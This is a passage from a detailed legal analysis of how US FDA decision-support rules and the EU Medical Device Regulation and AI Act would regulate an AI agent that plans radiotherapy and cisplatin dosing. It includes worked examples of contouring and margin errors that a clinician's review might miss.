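Even if a maker won all these points, it would still have to meet Criterion 3 with a plan that contains one prescription, one set of organ limits and one drug dose. FDA's enforcement discretion would help only if just one option were clinically appropriate. The workaround can therefore protect a product that reads signed reports and lists options. It is unlikely to protect an agent that turns a scan into a treatment plan, because the maker would be selling the same function as in FDA's radiotherapy example,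 split between two programs.

### Dividing one product into functions

FDA's policy on products with several functions defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The number of programs or tool calls does not matter. The agent's seven steps probably serve three purposes: planning the radiation, recommending the drug treatment, and showing the oncologist the relevant guideline. The radiation function is a device. The other two could qualify for the exemption or for enforcement discretion.

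FDA could still examine how the other functions affect the radiation function. The policy suggests questions for the maker, such as whether another function supplies data for a critical calculation, or shares code, memory or an output screen with the device function. The agent's guideline search does supply such data, because it helps to set the organ limits. One of the policy's examples, a product that diagnoses traumatic brain injury from electrical recordings of the brain and an electronic questionnaire, indicates what evidence FDA would expect. FDA does not evaluate the questionnaire itself, but the maker has to show that it has taken steps to limit inaccurate answers and that the algorithm can detect them. The agent's maker would similarly need to show that the product detects a wrong organ limit before the optimiser uses it.

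FDA also wants makers to separate the device function from the others as far as possible, in code, data and architecture. This is difficult for an agent because the same language model directs every step and has earlier results in its context. Where separation is not achievable, the maker should explain the dependencies and include them in its hazard analysis. Replacing the language model to improve the guideline search also changes how the agent plans radiation, so the maker has to consider whether that change needs a new submission to FDA.

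The arrangement does impose some of the reporting requirements that don't apply to exempt software. Even if the maker cannot tell which function caused a patient serious harm, it must report the event if the information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to the harm.

### An agent with no images

A second agent could plan only the cisplatin for the same patient. It would read the record, retrieve guidelines, choose a regimen and calculate the dose. None of these steps uses a scan, so the first two criteria are fairly easy to meet.

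FDA treats a single blood result as medical information and a stream of readings as a pattern, which fails Criterion 1, but it acknowledges a continuum between them. In its examples, FDA permits software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel (a set of routine blood tests), but not software that analyses serial readings of troponin, a marker of heart damage, over 24 hours. A kidney test before each of three cisplatin doses, given three weeks apart, is much closer to the metabolic panel.

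Whether the agent meets Criterion 3 depends on what it displays. FDA does not define a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Its examples of exempt software functions include listing the approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer, and the software may rank them. An instruction to give 182 mg of cisplatin on days 1, 22 and 43 is hard to describe as a list of options. It specifies one drug, one dose and three treatment days, and a nurse could carry it out without further calculation.

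FDA's statements about calculated doses do not settle the matter. Under its general software policy, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against simple calculations that medical schools teach and clinicians use routinely, such as body mass index. Multiplying a patient's body surface area by a dose the oncologist has chosen seems to fit that description. But the same policy lists programs that "calculate dosage or create a dosage plan for radiation therapy" as devices, and the wording leaves it unclear whether "calculate dosage" covers drugs or only radiation.

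The decision-support guidance is no clearer. In it, FDA says an insulin dose calculator fails Criterion 3 because the user is a patient, and does not mention that the calculator gives a single number. The single-answer products that FDA would leave unregulated do not include a drug dose calculator. The closest one recommends a specific antibiotic.

The most sensible approach is to ask who made the treatment decision. If the oncologist picks the three-week regimen and the software only does the arithmetic, the 182 mg dose follows from her choice. If the agent picks the regimen, judges that the patient's kidneys can tolerate it and displays one number, that number reflects the agent's treatment decision and is a specific output. The maker could avoid giving a specific output by showing both regimens, three doses of about 182 mg or weekly doses of about 73 mg, with the source for each and the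 relevant considerations for this patient. Enforcement discretion looks like a poor alternative here because either regimen could be clinically appropriate.

The maker can easily add a second option, and a hurried oncologist may take the one at the top of the list. But once the list satisfies Criterion 3, the agent's legal status depends entirely on Criterion 4. Time pressure is unlikely to keep the agent from meeting that criterion, because oncologists plan this treatment days ahead.

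FDA's examples illustrate the remaining requirements. One exempt product ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It shows the clinician which patient details it used in the search, how the maker selected the studies and how strong each study is. It also identifies the full reports and the studies that best match the patient, explains the ranking, and includes the warnings from the drugs' labels. A similarly designed product for depression is a device because the maker does not provide the full reports and the software does not identify the best-matching studies. A product that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the clinician cannot learn which variables most influenced its recommendations.

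For the cisplatin agent, the equivalent would include the measurements and test results it used (preferably dated), the guideline version, and the reason for ranking one regimen first. Most of this is easy to display, but the reason is harder because a language model can write a plausible one whether or not that reason determined the ranking.

In the March briefing, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Deoras said that a function using a language model may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. Deoras described no additional test for such products and referred makers to the existing recommendations. Deoras added that FDA may request evidence from usability testing when it doubts that a product meets the criterion. The image-free agent's status therefore depends on Criterion 4, but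 its maker has to judge how much explanation is enough.

### When a hospital builds the agent

A hospital could assemble either agent from a general-purpose language model, its own records and its existing planning tools. Under FDA's general software policy, anyone who creates a medical software system from multiple components, including off-the-shelf ones, may be a manufacturer. If the hospital writes the specifications and a contractor only does the programming, the hospital is the manufacturer.

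The company that supplies the language model is usually not a device manufacturer, because FDA excludes providers of general-purpose tools and infrastructure. That could change if the company promoted its model for treatment decisions. *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that more and more clinicians use language models for clinical decisions, although the models are not intended for that purpose. It adds that models marketed for that purpose would probably meet the criteria for regulation as devices.

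Under the policy, a licensed practitioner who creates software solely for use in their own practice, and does not promote it to others, is not a manufacturer and does not have to register, list the product or submit a premarket application. FDA extends this exception to colleagues in the same group practice, including a telehealth network. An oncologist could therefore build the radiotherapy agent for her group's patients without FDA premarket review or any legal requirement that the agent explain its plans, even though it would perform the same device function as a commercial one.

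It is less clear whether a hospital can use the exception. The statute refers to practitioners licensed to prescribe or administer drugs or devices, which does not obviously describe a company with thousands of employees. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) discusses hospitals' software separately from software that physicians design for their own use. It also covers other provider activities that FDA regulates, such as reprocessing single-use devices. JD Supra's *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems* warns that building or deploying AI tools still triggers existing device obligations. A hospital that licensed its agent to other hospitals would have a much weaker claim to the exception, since even an individual doctor loses it by promoting software for general use.

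### What device status requires

A maker unsure how FDA would regulate its agent can ask under section 513(g) of the Act. FDA generally replies by confidential letter within 60 days. If the agent is a device, its route to market depends on its risk class. FDA regulates radiotherapy planning software as a medical image management and processing system, which is a class II, or moderate-risk, device. Such devices normally need a 510(k), a submission showing that they are substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device.

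The agent's maker could cite an existing planning program in a 510(k), but the comparison would be open to question because a conventional program runs the calculations a planner requests, while the agent decides which calculations to run. FDA can refuse a 510(k) if new technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker could then submit a De Novo request, the route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable equivalent. If FDA grants it, later makers can cite the product in their own 510(k)s.

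These routes suit some products better than others. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, observes that FDA built its device system for static products and that adaptive algorithms still fit it poorly. Kim's *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) makes the broader complaint that FDA now assesses neural networks with billions of parameters through pathways designed for catheters and leg braces.

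Congress has partly addressed the difficulty of updating an agent. Under section 515C, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. A change control plan for an agent might cover yearly guideline updates and require the updated agent to handle a fixed set of past cases correctly before release. A new language model would be harder to include because it might call different tools in a different order, and the maker would have to specify in advance how to test treatment plans built in ways it had not yet seen.

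## What EU law requires instead

EU law has no counterpart to Criterion 4. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that a maker intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is a medical device, however clearly it explains its recommendations. EU law deals with clinician review mainly in the AI Act, which requires makers and hospitals to provide for human oversight.

The MDR's definition of a device is otherwise close to the American one. It covers software for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. It depends on the software's "intended purpose", the EU's term for intended use, which the maker sets through its label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation.

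### Which software is a device

The main guidance on software comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of member state representatives and chaired by the Commission. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced the current version on 17 June 2025. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) states that it is not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law.

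The European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?* turns the guidance into a flowchart. The maker first confirms that the product is software, and that it is not just an accessory to another device or a program for controlling one. Three questions remain:

1. Does the software do more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it?
2. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
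3. Does it have a medical purpose, as the MDR defines one?

If all three answers are yes, the software is a device. The question about individual patients excludes scientific literature, medical atlases and general treatment pathways, along with software that only pools data about populations.

A simple search falls outside the rules. MDCG defines simple search narrowly, as retrieving records by matching their metadata to search criteria, and gives library functions as an example. A hospital's guideline library with a search box is therefore not a device. A search that uses natural language processing is not simple if it contributes to a medical purpose. The agent's guideline search almost certainly does, because in the worked case a language model selects the passages that fit one man's cancer and uses them to set his organ limits.

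The guidance is more explicit about the rest of the plan. It treats decision support software as a device if it combines general medical knowledge with a patient's own data to recommend diagnosis or treatment. Its examples include radiotherapy planning systems and systems that calculate a patient's chemotherapy dose. So the cisplatin calculation, whose US status is uncertain, is a device function in the EU even if it only multiplies body surface area by a standard dose. MDCG adds that the risk of harm affects only the software's class, not whether it is a device.

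The Court of Justice had already taken a broad view of what counts as a medical device in *Snitem and Philips France* (case C-329/16), decided in December 2017 under the directive that preceded the MDR. Snitem, a French trade association for device makers, and Philips had challenged a French decree that required national certification of software for prescribing drugs. Philips sold such a program for intensive care and anaesthesia, and it already carried the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The Court held that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even when the software does not act in or on the human body.

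The Court based its test on whether the maker intended a medical purpose and whether the function used data about a particular patient. It did not take into account that clinicians can easily check drug-interaction alerts.

### The class of each step

The MDR has four risk classes. Makers certify most Class I products themselves. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body must take part before the product can carry the CE mark. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate to assess devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 of them for medical devices. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the European trade association for imaging, radiotherapy and health IT companies, explains that a higher class also means closer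 sampling of the technical file and more frequent reporting. Class III devices need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions.

Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software for monitoring the body has its own provision, and all other software is in Class I. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, notes that virtually no medical device software falls into Class I under this wording.

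Read literally, Rule 11 would put most cancer software in Class III, because a wrong treatment decision can kill. MDCG tempers this with a table based on a 2014 framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. In the table, the class depends on how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software's information contributes to the decision.

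| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

In the IMDRF's terms, software informs clinical management if it gathers information or sets out options without triggering action in the near term. It drives clinical management if it aids treatment or diagnosis, or helps to triage patients. MDCG offers the table only as an indication, with examples that include software in Class III that analyses images to diagnose melanoma. Although MDCG calls cancer a critical disease, it places software that ranks the available chemotherapy options for people with a BRCA gene mutation in Class IIa, because that software only informs management.

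Applied to the worked case as if each step were a separate product, the guidance gives roughly the following results.

| Step | Is it a device in the EU? | Likely class under the current Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the record | Not if it only finds and displays documents; yes if it interprets them for the treatment decision | IIa |
| 2. Contours the CT | Yes | IIb or III |
| 3. Retrieves the guideline | Not as a general library; yes if it selects advice for this patient | IIa |
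| 4. Sets the prescription and organ limits | Yes | IIb or III |
| 5. Runs the plan optimiser | Yes | IIb or III |
| 6. Calculates the cisplatin dose | Yes | IIa if it ranks regimens; IIb or III if it chooses one |
| 7. Writes one plan | Yes | IIb or III |

The optimiser has a firmer minimum class than the other steps. MDCG regards radiotherapy planning systems as controlling, monitoring or directly influencing the source of radiation, and Rule 9 of the same annex assigns Class IIb to software that does this to a therapeutic radiation machine. When two rules apply to one device, the stricter one prevails, so Rule 11 can raise the class but not lower it.

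For the finished plan, the choice between Class IIb and Class III depends on whether the agent treats the patient or drives his management. The oncologist's approval matters here because no radiation is delivered until she signs, so the maker can argue that the agent only aids treatment, which points to Class IIb. A notified body could reply that the agent belongs in Class III because the plan specifies every dose and leads directly to treatment, and an error in it could paralyse the patient. Both classes require a notified body to examine the product before anyone uses it.

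### One device or several

The maker sells seven steps as one product, but the software may come from several companies. Under the MDCG guidance, a maker can divide software into modules, some of which may not be devices. Planning a radiotherapy dose is a medical purpose, but storing a patient's history or sending invoices is not. The *Snitem* judgment likewise requires the CE mark only for modules that meet the definition of a device.

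The May 2025 draft of MDCG's revision covers modules in much more detail than the 2019 version. It requires the maker to identify the modules' boundaries and interfaces and tell users which modules carry the CE mark. If modules work together, the maker must show that the whole configuration is safe, including the connections between them. The assessment must also cover non-medical functions that the medical purpose depends on. The draft's example is a medical extension that appears inside a non-device host program. The extension's maker must assess the host's user interface because clinicians work through it.

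An agent's maker might buy a CE-marked contouring program and a CE-marked optimiser and add a language model to run them. In the worked case, the model would have a medical purpose of its own, because it selects the prescription, the organ limits and the drug regimen. The maker therefore could not justify describing it as only a coordinator, comparable to the host program. Even a model that only decided which tool to call next would affect the safety of the result. If it called the optimiser before a person had corrected the contours, the plan could be dangerous even though both certified programs worked as intended.

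The agent probably counts as one device, because it has one intended purpose, a treatment plan, and no step makes sense to the buyer without the others. It would then take the class of its riskiest function. A maker could still sell the guideline search separately in Class IIa, but calling the search a module of the planning agent would not exempt it from scrutiny. FDA reaches a similar position differently, by examining how an agent's other functions affect its device function. The EU draft goes further by having the maker tell users which parts are certified.

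Changes to the software raise the same issue of dependence. MDCG expects makers to assess how any change to a product's function, intended use or essential design affects its status and class. As under FDA's policy, a new language model would count as such a change, even if the contouring program and optimiser have not changed since the notified body reviewed them.

### Agents that hospitals build

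A hospital that assembles its own agent may be able to use Article 5(5) of the MDR, which relaxes the rules for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. Under this article, the hospital does not need a CE mark or a notified body, but it must meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system, document the device's design and performance, publish a declaration about it and review experience from its clinical use. The hospital may not manufacture the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.

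The hospital must also justify in its documentation that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs at an appropriate level of performance, and this condition could be decisive for an agent. Commercial planning software already exists, so the hospital would have to explain what its patients need that these products lack. Saving the planners' time would be a weak reason, because the condition concerns patients' needs.

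The US exception for practitioners who build software for their own practice requires no such justification. A European hospital has more freedom than a commercial maker but must still produce evidence that the agent is safe and keep that evidence for inspectors.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the conditions. A hospital could transfer an in-house device to another institution where public health, patient health or patient safety justified it, so a planning agent could spread from one hospital to others without a notified body assessing it. If an equivalent commercial product appeared later, the hospital would get a long transition period before it lost the exemption.

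### The proposed new Rule 11

The in-house changes are a small part of COM(2025) 1023, the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to amend the MDR and its sister regulation on diagnostic tests. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year. The Commission's summary lists software among the products that would move to lower risk classes. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that a Commission official said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid putting software in classes that are too high.

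Some commentators doubt that the new Rule 11 would do this. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that the rule largely confirms the industry's existing belief that almost all medical device software is at least Class IIa. COCIR considers Class I impossible under the proposed wording.

The proposed text starts by placing medical software in Class I and then lists exceptions for output "intended for a disease or condition" in the following situations:

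- Class III: a critical situation with a risk of causing death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb: a serious situation with a risk of causing a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention. Software that drives clinical management in a critical situation is also in this class.
- Class IIa: a non-serious situation. Software that drives management in a serious situation, or informs it in a critical or serious one, is also in this class.

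Read literally, the exceptions leave nothing in Class I, because every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the Class IIa exception covers all non-serious situations. This reading also makes the rule stricter than current guidance. For example, a list of chemotherapy options concerns a critical situation with a risk of death, so it would be in Class III, whereas MDCG now puts it in Class IIa.

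That result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rule, which separately puts software that drives management in critical situations in Class IIb. That provision would have little point if all software for critical situations were in Class III. The wording makes more sense if the unqualified phrases refer only to software that treats or diagnoses, which is how the IMDRF framework is organised. On this reading, the proposal would write MDCG's existing table into law, except that software that drives or informs management in a non-serious situation would drop from Class IIa to Class I.

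This second reading fits the Commission's stated aim better, but the phrase "treats or diagnoses" does not appear in the text, so a cautious notified body could follow the literal wording. Lawmakers could settle the matter by adding those three words. The choice would matter a great deal to the maker of an app for mild hay fever. The cancer agent would stay well above Class I, because its patients are in a critical situation on any reading.

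COCIR objects mainly to the words "inform" and "drive". It argues that their IMDRF definitions overlap and that makers can influence their software's class by choosing one word or the other in their statement of intended purpose. It is also unclear whether software must both gather information and offer several options to count as informing. If it must, a program that gives a single conclusion would usually count as driving management. COCIR adds that the IMDRF's newer 2025 document, which the Commission cited as a model, relies less on these categories.

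The criticism of the definitions is persuasive, but under the proposed text the distinction between driving and informing would change the class only in critical situations, where software that drives is in Class IIb and software that informs is in Class IIa. COCIR is wrong that the distinction would decide whether software stays in Class I. Software for a serious situation is in Class IIa either way, and the class for a non-serious situation is also the same either way. The distinction would therefore cause the most trouble for cancer software. The maker of the cisplatin agent could describe its output as options for the oncologist to consider and claim the lower class, even though the product in practice recommends one regimen.

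COCIR would replace the two words with a test of whether a health care professional oversees the output. Software for critical situations would be in Class IIa with such oversight and in Class III without it. Authorities could ask whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, whether that person can reject or override it, and whether the oversight is clinically meaningful or merely formal. COCIR's members include makers of radiotherapy equipment, who would benefit from the lower class. Rule 9 might still keep the plan optimiser in Class IIb, however.

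COCIR's proposal would bring EU law closer to Criterion 4, because a maker could face lighter regulation by arranging for a clinician to review the output. It shares that criterion's weakness, since it depends on whether the maker intends the output to be used with oversight. COCIR's questions about what happens in practice are better than its proposed wording, but that wording would not require a notified body to ask them.

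Other parts of the reform affect agents. Notified bodies would issue certificates without an expiry date and review devices periodically, instead of recertifying them at least every five years. For Class IIa and IIb devices, they would examine the technical documentation of only one representative device in a group, a category or a maker's whole portfolio. Where appropriate, the notified body and the maker would agree on a predetermined change control plan, which US law already provides for. The proposal also eases requirements for "well-established technology", but the law firm Osborne Clarke thinks adaptive or learning AI is unlikely to qualify in the short term.

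None of this was law in early December 2026. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament's public health committee has approved its version, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the same text. Until they do, the current Rule 11 applies.

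### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

An agent's class under Rule 11 also affects whether it is "high-risk" under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). Under Article 6(1), AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs a third-party assessment. This covers agents in Class IIa or above, but not a Class I agent that its maker certifies alone, at least by this route. A hospital's in-house agent also seems not to be high-risk under this provision, since no notified body assesses it.

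Four articles of the Act bear most directly on whether a clinician can review an agent's work.

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor how the system operates.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it may be unsafe.
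- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

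Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for training the oncologist and giving her the authority to reject a plan. The US exemption, including Criterion 4, requires neither. A hospital that scheduled one oncologist to approve forty plans in an afternoon would struggle to show that she had the support Article 26 also requires.

The Act is less specific than FDA's advice about what the output should show for each patient. Article 13 is mostly about the system in general, and a maker might satisfy it with good instructions that don't include the weight the agent used for a particular patient. Article 12 does not specify what a treatment-planning log must contain, so a log could record that the agent called the dose calculator at 10:42 but not which of three weights in the patient's file it entered. The Act also does not require the hospital to show the oncologist the log before she approves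 the plan.

The six-month minimum is short for radiotherapy. This patient's treatment takes seven weeks, and radiation damage to the spinal cord can appear months or years later. By then, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period might still have the plan in the patient's record but not the logs showing how the agent produced it.

Article 14 requires the maker to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly where the system gives recommendations for a person's decision. A maker might be able to claim compliance with an on-screen warning and an hour of training. The Act does not address the empirical question of whether awareness helps clinicians catch wrong advice. It also sets no minimum standard for how well human oversight must work, just as FDA's guidance sets none for independent review.

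The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would move that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest and give standards bodies more time. As proposed, the package would still apply the high-risk requirements directly to medical devices. On either timetable, the agent's maker does not have to comply with these articles in December 2026.

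The device reform would also change how the AI Act applies to the agent. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections, and the European Commission wants to move the Medical Device Regulation from Section A to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. Article 2(2) exempts products under Section B, which include cars and civil aircraft, from nearly all of the Act. The Commission instead takes the high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules under each sector's own law. After the move, the agent's maker and the hospital would have the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 only if device law imposed equivalent ones.

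The MDR has no provision as explicit as Article 14. It requires makers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible and to consider users' training and working conditions. A notified body could interpret that to cover automation bias but is not obliged to look for it. Supporters can point out that a notified body already assesses these products and that two overlapping sets of requirements add cost. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing and inspection companies with a commercial interest in independent checks, criticised the committee's version, warning that fewer such checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

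### Review as an exit and review as a duty

The ranked list of chemotherapy drugs gives the clearest comparison between the two systems. FDA's example is exempt, while MDCG's is a Class IIa device. MDCG's version also uses the results of imaging tests, but it would still fall under the MDR without them. An American maker can avoid regulation by explaining the ranking well, but a European maker with an equally good explanation still needs a notified body.

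In the US, making software easier to check can help a maker keep it outside device regulation, provided that the software could also meet the other three criteria. This is a useful incentive for an agent that plans only the cisplatin, but it does little for the radiotherapy agent, which fails Criterion 1 anyway. In the EU, good explanations may help the maker satisfy the notified body, and later perhaps Article 14, but they do not take the product outside either law.

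The consequences of a poor review also differ. For an exempt American product, the clinician's review may be the only check. In the EU, an outside body would already have assessed the product, or at least the maker's quality system and a sample of its documentation, and the maker would have to report serious incidents. These requirements can also delay useful, low-risk software or keep it from European patients altogether. The Commission's evaluation found that the MDR's costs were often disproportionate and had reduced the availability of some innovative devices.

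The full agent in the worked case is a device under both US and EU law, so neither system relies on the oncologist alone, and the legal difference is smaller than the comparison of exemptions suggests. The AI Act would add specific duties to support her review, but they have not taken effect, and the pending reform may remove them before they do. In that case, general device rules on instructions and use errors would still protect her, as would any questions the notified body chose to ask about how she would check the plan.

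## What a clinician would have to check in a chained plan

The radiotherapy agent is a device because it analyses a scan, so FDA does not need to ask whether an oncologist could review the basis for its plan. If FDA did have to ask, and Criterion 4 applied to the whole finished plan, the maker would have to supply the basis for a radiation prescription, a set of organ limits, a dose distribution and a drug dose. An oncologist would have to be able to judge all of it.

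### FDA's passing and failing examples

Five examples in FDA's guidance turn on Criterion 4 alone. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, reproduces them in full.

Three products pass the independent-review test. One lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by matching the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographics to practice guidelines. Its output shows how the patient fits the criteria for each option and whether any expected information was missing from the record. The second is the ranked list of chemotherapy drugs, which identifies the studies behind the ranking. The third suggests follow-up for a chronic lung disease from the patient's age and daily step count. It shows the date of the measurement and warns of missing days or erratic readings.

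Two products fail the independent-review test. The first suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker states the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients, and trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. But the clinician cannot tell which information the software took from the patient's record or whether the validation data were independent of the development data. The second, the ranked list of depression treatments, shows its inputs but lacks the study details that the chemotherapy list includes.

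This standard is demanding, but every product that meets it gets from the patient's data to its list in effectively one step. The clinician compares a fact she can look up with a rule or study she can read. None of these products uses its own conclusions as inputs to a further calculation. In the chained plan, most of the inputs to steps 4 to 7 are the agent's own earlier results, so a maker can disclose every input to a step without showing that any of them is right.

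### The audit, step by step

The FDA's first recommendation, to state the intended use, applies mainly to the product as a whole. The table shows how the other three apply to each step.

| Step | Inputs to disclose | Validation to disclose | What to show for this patient | Could the oncologist judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the record | Which documents, from which dates | How often it extracts a wrong value | Each value with its date and source, and any conflicting values | Yes, with the record open |
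| 2. Contours the CT | Scan type and quality | Accuracy for each organ, and on which patients | Outlines drawn on the slices | Yes, slice by slice |
| 3. Retrieves the guideline | Which guidelines it can search | How often it misses the relevant passage | The passage, its version and the alternatives it rejected | She can judge what it found, but not easily what it missed |
| 4. Sets prescription and limits | Stage, contours, guideline | How often specialists agree with its choices | A source for each limit, and any departure from it | Yes, this is her own field |
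| 5. Runs the optimiser | Contours, objectives, machine data | Measured accuracy of the dose calculation | Dose on the slices, and the objectives it missed | The result, yes; the calculation needs a physicist |
| 6. Calculates cisplatin | Height, weight, kidney function, hearing, other drugs | Tests of the formulas and of the choice of regimen | The formulas with this patient's numbers in them | The arithmetic, yes; the choice may need a medical oncologist or pharmacist |
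| 7. Writes one plan | All earlier results | How often the text departs from them | A link from each statement to its step | Each statement, yes; omissions, hardly |

The oncologist can judge most of what happens inside a single step if she has the source beside the result. The validation column is harder because she has to absorb separate evidence on a contouring program, a guideline search, an optimiser and a language model, and none of that evidence covers the combination. A maker may have tested its optimiser on contours that people had corrected, and those results don't show how it performs on contours that nobody has checked. The mammography example suggests that FDA would also want to know whether the validation cases were in the language model's training data. Developers of general-purpose models rarely publish their training data in enough detail to answer that. The agent's maker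 could respond by testing the whole chain on new patients and disclosing the results.

No one person has all the expertise the table calls for. Radiation oncologists know tumours and organ limits, medical physicists know dose calculation, and pharmacists know how drugs behave in failing kidneys. Criterion 4 requires the maker to enable "such health care professional", meaning the person who receives the recommendation, to review its basis. On a strict reading, the oncologist must be able to review everything herself, and a physicist's approval of step 5 would not help the maker meet the criterion. A more practical reading would let each professional review the recommendation in their own field. FDA's guidance does not discuss review by a team.

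Radiotherapy already involves long chains of steps. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites a 2009 estimate of about 270 steps between the first consultation and the delivery of treatment, around 100 of them in planning. No oncologist repeats them all, but in a conventional clinic other people handle the intermediate results. A dosimetrist, the specialist who prepares the radiation plan, may notice a badly outlined gland while setting the objectives for it. An agent that does this work removes those chance inspections unless its maker adds checks to replace them.

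### A gland with a piece missing

The parotid glands, in front of the ears, make much of the saliva. A widely used limit for the mean dose to a parotid is 26 Gy. *Differences in Parotid Dosimetry and Expected Normal Tissue Complication Probabilities* attributes this limit to Eisbruch and colleagues, who found that most glands given a higher mean dose produced little saliva and did not recover significantly.

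Suppose that the gland has a volume of 30 cubic centimetres but the contouring program outlines only 24. The outlined part receives a mean of 24 Gy. The missed 6 cubic centimetres, which lie next to the tumour, receive 50 Gy. The true mean is:

(24 × 24 + 6 × 50) ÷ 30 = 876 ÷ 30 = 29.2 Gy

The plan shows a dose of 24 Gy, within the gland's limit, when the gland actually receives 3.2 Gy more than the limit. The optimiser has worked as designed, because it reports the dose to the outline it was given. It was also not set to spare the tissue outside that outline, so the contouring error may have caused some of the excess dose as well as hiding it. With the same doses, the gland would exceed its limit even if the outline missed much less of it, just over 2.3 cubic centimetres.

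The Dice score, the standard measure of contour quality, would not raise suspicion about the faulty outline. It is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1. If the faulty outline lies wholly inside the true gland, it scores 2 × 24 ÷ (24 + 30), or 0.89. *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues, 2025), a Norwegian study of 20 head and neck patients, reports an average of 0.81 for unedited AI contours across the organs scored. A maker could truthfully advertise a score of 0.89 even though its software had produced this plan.

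Errors this large seem uncommon. Søbstad and colleagues found that AI contours changed the left parotid's mean dose by 0.48 Gy on average, with a standard deviation of 1.66 Gy, so an error of 5.2 Gy would be an outlier. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* compared automatic and manual contours against the same dose limits. Only 1.7 per cent of the violations appeared with the manual contours alone, as in this case, while 24.6 per cent appeared with the automatic contours alone, so that system was much more likely to raise a false alarm than to hide a real violation.

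The oncologist could see the error on the CT slices, where some gland tissue would lie outside the outline. It would not show in the dose-volume histogram, which covers only the tissue inside the outline.

A wrong target can go unnoticed in the same way. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, deliberately entered the wrong margins into a prototype that contours and plans prostate treatment automatically. The margin is a border around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning. The plans met their dose objectives on the targets the software had used. On the correct targets, the median dose reaching at least 98 per cent of the prostate volume fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

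### An old blood test

Cisplatin can damage the kidneys, so the agent has to estimate how well they work before it proposes a dose. The usual evidence is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys slow down. For a man, the Cockcroft-Gault formula turns it into an estimated clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

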